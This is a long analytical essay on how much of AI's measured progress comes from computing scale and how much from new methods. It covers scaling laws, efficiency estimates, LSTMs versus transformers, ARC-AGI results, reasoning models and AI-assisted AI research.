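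Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, not because it is better than its rivals. She argues that such lotteries delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. The neural networks of the 1990s fit this description well. Her argument may also apply to their later success, because the 2012 contest did not give every method the same amount of computing. It showed that neural networks were the best choice on the machines people had, but not that they were the best idea.

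*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence what hardware companies build, for example by writing software for a new kind of chip before it is widely available. But designing hardware around an idea does not guarantee success, as the failure of Lisp machines showed. Hooker worries more that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try anything else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this concern to today's chips, which suit the transformer, the design behind current language models. Text diffusion, a different way of generating text, might be better in the long run but still lose for lack of efficient hardware.

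Supporters of any failed method can blame the hardware, so the hardware lottery is a reason to test a neglected idea but little evidence that it will work. It is much stronger evidence if the method improves with more resources, as neural networks had been shown to do by 2010. The networks in Cireşan's table ranged from two hidden layers to five, and each larger one made fewer mistakes.

### 1986 methods on 2012 machines

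For handwritten digits, the methods of 1986 would have come close to the records of 2010 if someone had run them on a graphics card with distorted images and suitable starting weights. Speech recognition was probably similar. Bengio and colleagues recall that two groups with specialised chips made neural networks competitive at recognising speech sounds years before students with Nvidia cards slightly beat the best system in 2009. Those students first trained each layer without labels. This step seemed essential at the time, but rectified linear units and shortcut connections later made it much less important for training deep networks.

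The answer is less certain for photographs. A network would have needed convolution, which was also available by 1989. With ImageNet and graphics cards, an old-style convolutional network would probably have overtaken hand-designed features within a few years of 2012, though perhaps not in that year's contest. The main reason for doubt is that we have no figure for how much dropout contributed. More computing power alone would not have been enough for networks of a hundred layers or more, because even a plain 34-layer network still did poorly after more training.

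Karpathy's repetition of the 1989 experiment helps to separate the effect of new ideas from that of computing power. His laptop trained the original network in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times faster than the 1989 workstation, but the extra speed alone did not make the network more accurate. Modern methods, including dropout and rectified units, cut its errors on the test images from about 80 to about 30 without new training examples. Adding more examples reduced the errors further.

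The new ideas and the added computing power also depended on each other. Finding out that dropout works takes many training runs, most of them failures. On an ordinary processor, each run of AlexNet would have taken well over a month. Some of the new ideas probably came when they did because experiments had become faster. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar argue that progress lasted only once new algorithms and designs had eased the formal limits on older methods. This is true of very deep networks, but it leaves out how researchers found those designs.

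A researcher who gave up on deep networks in 1995 had sound evidence that they trained badly and that other methods did better on the small datasets then available. This evidence applied only to networks small enough to train at the time. Minsky and Papert had proved limits on the perceptron that also held for larger machines of the same design, but nobody had such a proof for convolutional networks. Supporters of convolutional networks had no measured trend either, so neither side could have known then whether the method was wrong or only lacked data and computing power.

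## How much of AI's measured progress comes from scale?

Researchers can measure how much a past change of method contributed by estimating how much computing power the old and new methods need to reach the same score, then taking the ratio. A method that needs a tenth of the computing power contributes as much as a computer ten times faster.

### Dividing the credit

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained well-known image-recognition networks from successive years. By 2019, a network could match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy with 44 times less computing, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) recounts. If the same gain held at larger scales, a laboratory using the newer method in 2019 with 100 times AlexNet's computing power could match what the 2012 method would need 4,400 times as much to achieve.

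1. The better method makes each operation worth 44 of the old ones.
2. The larger budget provides 100 times as many operations.
3. With AlexNet's own method, the laboratory would therefore have needed 44 × 100 = 4,400 times AlexNet's computing power for the same result.
4. Because the two factors multiply, researchers divide the credit by logarithms. The logarithm of 44 is 1.64 and that of 4,400 is 3.64, so the method gets 45 per cent of the credit and computing power gets 55 per cent.

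Multiplying the factors is valid only if the newer method is still 44 times as efficient when the budget is 100 times larger, but Hernandez and Brown measured the 44-fold gain only at AlexNet's accuracy.

### Six fields in 2013

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Grace (2013) concluded that better algorithms had contributed between half as much and about as much as better hardware. Chess programs had gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades, and hardware accounted for roughly half of that. Go programs had gained about one handicap stone a year, and hardware accounted for a similar share.

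Grace's clearest case was software for planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. Someone had tested versions of one program from 1991 to 2007 on the same 1,852 problems, apparently on the same hardware, and found that its speed roughly doubled every year. But she warned that people had drawn attention to this field because it had improved so much. In competitions for programs that solve true-or-false formulas, where results are published whether or not they are impressive, performance rose by only 5 to 15 per cent a year.

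Machine learning looked unpromising in Grace's survey, where gains in percentage accuracy diminished steeply. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told her colleagues that software for vision and language usually levelled off well below human ability and then improved extremely slowly. AlexNet had already won its contest by then, and AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, later added a note that machine learning had progressed faster since the survey. Grace had also pointed out that percentages can mislead. A one-point gain from 98 to 99 per cent accuracy, for example, halves the errors.

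### The formula for language models

Researchers who study language models have a more exact tool, the scaling law, a measured regularity linking a model's error to its size, data or computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the most widely used version in 2022:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token of a text, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers find the other constants by fitting the formula to many training runs. Training takes about 6ND operations, so for a fixed number of operations, a larger model has to train on less text.

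Hoffmann's group found that a model's weights and its training text should grow at the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, a developer should use ten times as many weights and ten times as much text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended putting more of the increase into model size and less into text. Later researchers traced the difference to the small models Kaplan's group used, some weights it left out of its count, and a setting it kept constant that should have varied with model size.

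In a simplified case, the waste from such a mistake grows with the budget. Suppose α and β are both 0.3 and the two error terms start out equal. If a developer makes the model 30 times larger with every hundredfold increase in budget, the amount of training text can grow only 3.3 times. After the first increase, the model is as good as a balanced one with 70 times the original budget. After the second, the developer is spending 10,000 times the original budget on a model that a balanced plan would match with about 2,600 times. The balanced plan therefore reduces the budget needed by a factor of 1.4 after the first increase and 3.9 after the second, although the idea behind it is the same.

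The formula predicts the average error of one kind of model on one kind of text, and does not help predict the next improvement in method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the reducible error (the part above E) fell in proportion to computing power raised to −0.093. Hoffmann's group, who used different text and divided it into tokens differently, got −0.154. Halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 times as much computing power at the first exponent and 90 times at the second.

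### Halving every eight months

Ho and colleagues fitted a version of the formula to more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023. They treated better methods as equivalent to extra weights and extra text, in amounts that grow exponentially with time. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it fell by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. The computing power used for training grew about a millionfold over the same years, which accounts for a little under two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

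They also calculated how much each factor improves the predictions, averaged over every possible order of adding the factors. By this measure, computing power accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement.

The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000. Newer methods and larger budgets also arrived together, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of improvement could be as much as nine times slower.

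### Recurrent networks against transformers

Before 2017, most neural language models were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary, a list of numbers that they update at every step. The most successful kind, long short-term memory (LSTM), learns which parts of the summary to keep and which to overwrite. Even so, it can only use information from 500 tokens back if that information has lasted through 500 updates.

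A transformer can use information from every earlier token directly, so a relevant word 500 tokens back is only one step away. For each token, it computes a relevance score for every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the earlier tokens' information. If three earlier tokens score 2, 0 and 0, a standard formula gives them weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. During training, the transformer can also process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits graphics processors.

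Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformers to reach a reducible error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Based on the slope measured for transformers, going from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times as much computing for a transformer and about 100 times as much for an LSTM.

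Most other inventions did not follow this pattern. The group took a modern transformer and undid four changes made since 2017, including the way it represents word order. The curves for the old and new transformers stayed nearly parallel. Most of the individual changes the group tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. For small models, the measured total gain since the LSTM was a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying all the separate gains.

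The efficiency gains since the LSTM come to a factor of 3,360 when extrapolated to a typical large training budget of 2023. This is the product of 352 from the move to early transformers, 3.7 from growing weights and text in balance, and only 2.6 from everything else. Training budgets grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so a factor of 352 corresponds to roughly four years of growth. By this estimate, transformers in about 2019 predicted text as well as LSTMs would have in 2023.

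Much larger LSTMs might therefore have eventually matched the transformer at text prediction. But the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, and the estimate counts only operations. An LSTM has to process a passage in order, so the same number of operations can take it much longer.

The extrapolation is also long. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, about five orders of magnitude below 2023 compute budgets. Gundlach's group admits that more careful tuning might improve the larger LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but hardly any time scaling LSTMs.

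### Why the shares do not add up

On the group's figures, changing from an LSTM to a transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in small training runs and about 77 at the budgets of 2017. A laboratory that changes its method while small and then grows will attribute a gain of 7.9 to the method and the rest to scale, while one that grows first will attribute a gain of 77 to the method, even though both end up with the same model. Nearly a factor of ten comes from having the method and the scale together, and arithmetic cannot assign it to either one.

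Ho's group averaged over the possible orders in 2024, which produces a single answer but does not remove the problem. The group's main formula assumes that better methods cut the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Some formulas with changing slopes, which drop this assumption, fitted the data almost as well, so the data could not settle whether the assumption was true.

Measured progress depends just as much on the choice of baseline. Some recent transformers use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year simply because budgets are growing, while they remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

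Inventions whose benefits appear at scale are also hard to recognise in small experiments. LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers when both are small enough, so a laboratory with little computing power in 2017 might have tried the transformer and reasonably dropped it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* summarises a review of past inventions, which found that the largest advances took a great deal of computing to develop and confirm.

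### From 2 to 60 times a year

Two estimates from December 2025 are much higher than the earlier ones. The table gives the factor by which the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction relative to LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
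| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks and assuming that capability equals k log F + b. Here F is the computing power used in training, k is how much capability rises with log F, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e<sup>Δb/k</sup>. With the paper's central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, it falls about sixfold each year.

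The estimate of k comes from just three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The families gave values from 0.12 to 0.20. With Δb fixed at 0.297, raising k across that range lowers the answer from 12 to 4.4. The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

MIRI's technical governance team used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it found the models that had reached that level with less computing than any before them, and drew a line through those points to estimate how fast the computing needed was falling. The median line gives a fall by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. Some lines rest on two or three models, and the estimates range from a factor of 2 to 30,000. The team expected a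 factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

These high figures describe matching earlier results, which is easier than achieving them first. Once a large model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training computation, but it could not have been trained this way without the larger model. The figures also include training that developers do after a model has learned to predict text, which the studies of text prediction leave out.

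Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the "Rosetta Stone" paper, criticised MIRI's estimate in the comments on the post. He first attributed the result to two inefficient models, but withdrew this when a new calculation without them gave 44 instead of 60 and left the median at 16. He still thought the estimate was too high as a measure of how fast the computation needed for training falls, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and because reasoning models move some computation from training to use. He agreed that the older figure of about 3 was too low for catching up to existing capabilities.

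Most of the studies count better data as an improvement in method, so its share of all these gains is unknown. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports the results of combining different model designs and training texts from 2019 to 2025. Better text contributed more than better designs, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models hardly mattered. Most of the texts they compared are also much larger than those of 2019, so part of the gain from "better data" is a gain from scale.

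Even when estimates agree, they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three well-known estimates that put progress at 3 or 4 times a year and finds that two are about the cost of training a model and the third is about the cost of running one. I would put little weight on any single estimate.

### Moore's hours of speech

This kind of extrapolation can be checked in speech recognition, because Moore (2003) published one in advance. *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* used results from a program that transcribed broadcast news. The program got 33.3 per cent of words wrong when it had one hour of transcribed recordings to learn from, 20.7 per cent with 33 hours, 19.1 per cent with 67 and 18.0 per cent with 123.

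Such results lay close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours of speech. Moore extended the lines from several experiments and found that near-perfect recognition would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours. By his rough estimate, a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech. With that much training, the programs would still get 10 to 20 per cent of words wrong. He concluded that the field needed a new approach that would change the slope.

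His range understates how uncertain the answer was. People made about a tenth as many errors as the programs, so to match them the programs had to cut their error rate from 18 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. A straight line through the last three measurements reaches that rate at about 330,000 hours. A power law, the form used in the formula for language models, fits the same measurements equally well but reaches it at about 300 billion hours.

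The slope did change. Grace reports that in 2012 Moore thought the error on conversational speech was levelling off at between 20 and 50 per cent. In 2016, Microsoft announced an error just under 6 per cent on a standard set of telephone conversations, about the same as professional transcribers. Its neural networks were trained on some 2,000 hours of speech, far less than Moore's straight lines implied they would need, although transcribing telephone calls is a different task from transcribing news broadcasts.

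Moore was right that the speech recognition programs of 2003 needed a better method. After developers found one, those who wanted a recogniser that worked almost anywhere also trained it on an amount of speech that Moore had thought absurd. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022 to handle many languages, accents and recording conditions, learned from 680,000 hours.

### Scores that only one method can reach

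Two methods can be compared by how much computing power they need only if both can reach the same score. A perceptron whose units each receive a limited number of points can't solve the parity problem, however many units it has, so no such comparison is possible there. A benchmark can also be too hard to measure progress between weaker models. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the second was much more capable.

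Ho, Denain and colleagues address this problem by linking hard benchmarks to easier ones through models tested on both. The link depends on treating each model's capability as a single number. That works fairly well on average, but Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images. The scale could therefore rate an old model's overall capability quite accurately and still be wrong about a particular skill the model lacks.

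This way of measuring progress barely captures some inventions. Training a model to follow instructions changes what people can do with it but may not improve its text prediction at all. Gundlach's group cites an estimate that the change to reasoning models helped about as much as using ten times the computing power to train a model on text, though reasoning models need much more computing for each answer. An average like that can include both tasks on which larger versions of the older models would have improved and tasks on which they would still have failed.

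## Do large language models fit the pattern?

Hardly anyone disputes that language models predict text better when they are larger and train on more of it, but people disagree about whether this improvement leads all the way to general intelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has believed since 2017 that it does. He told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that clever techniques matter much less than a few ingredients, chiefly computing power, a large and varied supply of data, long training, and a training goal that keeps rewarding improvement. Such goals include predicting text and, in reinforcement learning, solving problems with checkable answers.

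A careful supporter could put the argument this way:

1. A model can predict text very well only if it knows a good deal about what the text describes. Predicting the last line of a proof, for instance, takes some mathematics.
2. Prediction error has fallen steadily over many orders of magnitude of computing power, and scores on practical tasks have risen as it fell.
3. Reinforcement learning adds skills that text teaches badly, and it also gives better results with more computing.
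4. Effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, is growing about tenfold a year.
5. So unless general intelligence requires some ability that this kind of training cannot produce, the models will reach it.

The figure in the fourth step comes from *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) on what might follow human-level AI. They estimate that each year chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to ten.

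This is better evidence than the Georgetown translators or the founders of symbolic AI had, because it includes many measurements and many tests set by outsiders. But nobody has a formula that connects prediction error to general intelligence, so the last step still depends on the condition after "unless". The growth rate also includes gains from new ideas. Chips and spending alone give a factor of 3.75 a year, or about 740 over five years. Including better algorithms raises the five-year factor to 180,000. Many forecasts described as scaling therefore assume that researchers will keep improving the method, even if mostly in small steps.

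### What the critics think is missing

Once training ends, a language model's weights usually stay fixed. The model can use anything in its context, the text it is working with, but it carries nothing into a new conversation unless someone has saved notes for it. Changing the weights during use is risky because training on new material tends to overwrite what the network learned before. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind who moved from chief executive to chairman in August 2026 (Engadget, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, 2026), thinks AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes him naming continual learning and better memory as examples. He still puts AGI at about 2030, give or take a year, so he evidently expects the breakthroughs soon.

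Amodei thinks a long enough context may achieve much of what continual learning would. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a context ten times as long takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Genewein and colleagues point to newer designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the context, and to systems that look up stored material when needed. They class such work as an evolution of the current paradigm, and reserve the term "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure.

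Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators and a former chief scientist of OpenAI, made a broader complaint in November 2025. He told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. A teenager, he said, learns to drive in about ten hours. Models are also trained on far more language than people hear. By Moore's rough estimate, a ten-year-old has heard 10,000 hours of speech, which is perhaps 90 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. The models do have far more knowledge than any ten-year-old, and they can often use an invented word correctly after it appears once in their context. Sutskever added later that scaling would keep producing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing. Steadily rising scores are therefore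 consistent with his view.

Yann LeCun's objection concerns models of the world. He left Meta to start a company that builds systems meant to predict the consequences of actions, and the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he does not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of visual data, roughly as much as all the text a large model trains on. But much of what we see hardly changes from one second to the next, and people born blind reason well, so the amount of visual data cannot be the whole explanation.

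Two experiments suggest what a network can learn about a world it never sees. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the discs' positions from the network's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, its predictions changed to match. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It gave valid directions almost every time, but its answers implied a map with impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent. Both networks were tiny by current standards. Still, the taxi experiment shows that a network can predict familiar cases almost perfectly and have a bad map.

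Genewein and colleagues mention a related problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. Suppose a model learns from the records of doctors who prescribed a strong drug only after a positive test, and the records leave out the test. In those records, a prescription is good evidence of a positive test. When the model itself writes the prescription, it may continue as if the patient had tested positive. A model can learn not to make this mistake by acting and seeing the results, which is one reason to add reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues list this problem and hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, among those that might require major changes, though they say newer models have reduced all of them to some degree.

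Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, proposes an "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and he doubts that they could form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. According to the paper, a modern model whose training text contained only science from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」 超知能に至る4つの経路と6つのボトルネック* (一色, 2026) notes that the paper also quotes Hassabis as saying that today's AI clearly could not derive general relativity from what Einstein knew.

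Almost no human could do this either. General intelligence includes forming new concepts, but people needed centuries, instruments and one another to get from Newton to Einstein. A fair version of the test would let the machine run experiments. If it had to wait for chemicals to react or organisms to grow, extra computing power would help only with the thinking in between.

### What the AAAI survey asked

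The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the most quoted survey on this question in its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent worked in universities and 53 per cent in North America. Seventy-six per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

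The respondents were not a random sample of AI researchers, and academics have less experience of very large training runs than people at the companies that pay for them. The wording is also ambiguous, because someone who thinks AGI needs a transformer with better memory could call that a current approach or a new one and answer either way. The report appeared in March 2025, before many of the results that now matter most.

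Company researchers are not obviously more confident in the unchanged method. Genewein and colleagues describe a "relatively broad consensus" that the current method will not reach human-level AGI. That method trains a transformer on human data, tunes it, fixes its weights and lets it reason before answering. In November, Genewein returned to the subject in *What comes after AGI?* (2026), which again treats paradigm shifts as a separate route from scaling. According to the Russian summary *Что будет после AGI* (2026), the essay says scientists have not agreed on whether existing architectures can overcome the remaining weaknesses. This is compatible with the broad consensus, since most researchers expect the method to need additions but disagree about how radical those additions must be.

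Better definitions would settle only part of this. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people in the same organisations who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted most of their report for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under human direction.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet built a test that he expected larger models to fail. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling every closed outline with yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply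 it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the test and has made it harder twice.

| Version | Task | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Grid puzzles | GPT-3, 0%; GPT-4o, 5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Grid puzzles that combine several rules | 0% without reasoning; below 5% with it | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% (February 2026) |
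| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The first version lasted five years, until a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on it in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet had been right about scaling up text prediction. In a 2025 talk, he estimated that developers had scaled it up about 50,000-fold since 2019 and gained roughly ten percentage points on his puzzles. He also accepted that o3 was something new, and called its ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks a surprising and important step.

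Anyone who took the near-zero scores as a lasting barrier was wrong each time. The scores stayed low for a shorter period with each version, about eleven months for the second and a little over five for the third. Part of the gain may come from developers training on similar puzzles, which Chollet's definition would count as skill gained from training data rather than as intelligence.

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, come from the same day but from different harnesses. A harness is the program that passes the model each screen of the game and controls how much of the earlier play it can still consult. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that uses features OpenAI designed for managing a long context. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other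 models, while the higher one better describes what a customer could build with it. The gap supports Hassabis's emphasis on memory, but it also counts against the idea that memory needs a deep breakthrough, because engineering around the same model made the difference.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, no single version of his test could prove that a machine is generally intelligent, but whenever AI systems initially score low on a new version, it shows that they still lack something.

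### Two reports of a wall

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws described how well models predict words, not how well they understand them, that the models were unreliable and made things up, and that progress would require combining neural networks with explicit symbols. ChatGPT appeared eight months later. GPT-3 had scored 44 per cent on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on it in March 2023.

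The article's forecast about what the models would be able to do quickly proved wrong. Marcus has replied that he meant reliability, and he has a better case there. Models still invent facts, and four years after the article, Genewein and colleagues still named hallucination as a problem that might need more than an extension of the current method. Marcus can also point out that models now do much of their most dependable work by writing and running programs, which is a way of using explicit symbols. But his prediction of "a wall" didn't specify a measure, a level or a date, so almost any outcome could fit it.

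In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's coming model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters in the same week that the gains from scaling up training on text had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 36.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 9.3 per cent for the older GPT-4o and 87.3 per cent for o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

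A larger model was still clearly better, but another method gave a much larger gain for far less money. The reports were right about diminishing returns from one kind of training, but readers who took them as a forecast that AI as a whole would slow down were wrong, because developers moved their computing power to the other method. Genewein and colleagues say that the later stages of training have begun to cost more than the original training on text.

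### Are reasoning models a new idea?

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model. Developers give it problems with known answers, let it write many long attempts at each, check the final answers, and adjust the weights so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described an especially simple case, in which it took a model trained on text and rewarded it only for correct answers and a tidy format. The model's score on the same AIME contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

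Those who call this an extension can point out that nothing in it was new. The network was still a transformer, reinforcement learning was decades old, and users had found by 2022 that models did better if asked to work step by step. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, also found that the extra training made models more dependable at solving problems they could already solve. The reasoning models they tested did better on the first attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems.

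But reliability matters more as problems get longer. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 200 attempts, which is practical if something can check the answers. It completes a 200-step solution about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 99 per cent per step, the model completes the 200-step solution once in seven or eight attempts.

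Writing down intermediate steps also changes what a transformer can compute. A transformer's number of layers limits how many steps, each depending on the last, it can carry out before producing the next token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares transformers that answer immediately with ones that write intermediate steps first. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no transformer of fixed depth can trace computer programs of every length and state the result immediately, but one that records the program's state after each step can.

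Holding the method fixed gives different results for different tasks. Andrej Karpathy's rule of thumb was that half a version number of GPT meant about ten times as much computing in training, so the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 gives a rough estimate of how much scores improve with computing. On the AIME, that step multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 5.7. At the same rate, a model that answered without long reasoning would have needed about 27 times the computing of GPT-4.5 to match o3-mini. On ARC-AGI-1, the step raised the score only from 5 to 10.3 per cent, and matching o3's 75.7 per cent would have taken about 17,000 times the computing of GPT-4.5. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, it would have taken a little over two years to match o3-mini on the AIME and about seven to match o3 on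 ARC-AGI-1.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 provide only two data points for a trend, and they differ in more than size, so any conclusion from them is tentative. Reasoning models look like an extension of ordinary models on short problems that those models were already beginning to solve. On long problems and unfamiliar puzzles, they meet the definition of a conceptual advance, because nobody at the time could have supplied the extra computing that ordinary models would have needed to match them. Most of the new power comes from writing out the steps, a practice that predates the reinforcement learning that made it reliable.

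### Could AI systems find the missing ideas?

If general intelligence needs further ideas, AI may find some of them. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the second estimate, and people supervised the work. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still chose the priorities. More than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads Google DeepMind, said that using AI to help build its successors had caused the recent leap in the company's models, according to Business Standard's *Google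 DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*.

These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how many new ideas it contributes. A system could write nearly all the code for experiments that people had thought of.

The futurist Ramez Naam has looked at how much research the extra activity produces. He reports that at OpenAI, token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than 1,000 times as many tokens. The experiments may also have become larger or better chosen, which the count would not show. But writing code was evidently not the only thing limiting the researchers.

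Forecasts of runaway progress usually assume much better returns. In a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that Naam describes, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so 1,000 times as many AI researchers would produce 1,000 times the output. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the research effort makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, so the same increase in researchers would make it improve nearly 14,000 times as fast. If the returns were as poor as those from OpenAI's tokens, the output would only double. Naam finds that adding agents to a team speeds up work they can already do but helps much less with harder problems, where the gains from each further tenfold increase often shrink, though he admits that the experiments are few.

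Full automation would not by itself make progress accelerate. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes research twice as productive, but each doubling also requires eight times as much research as the one before. Each doubling would then take four times as long as the last, even with no humans involved. Naam tentatively estimates that the present feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, and he expects that changing this would require conceptual breakthroughs.

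In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human preferences, expects much faster gains within a year or two. He thinks AI will automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. Genewein and colleagues offer some support. They note that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and that training more people takes years and is expensive. With effective computing power growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about 15 months.

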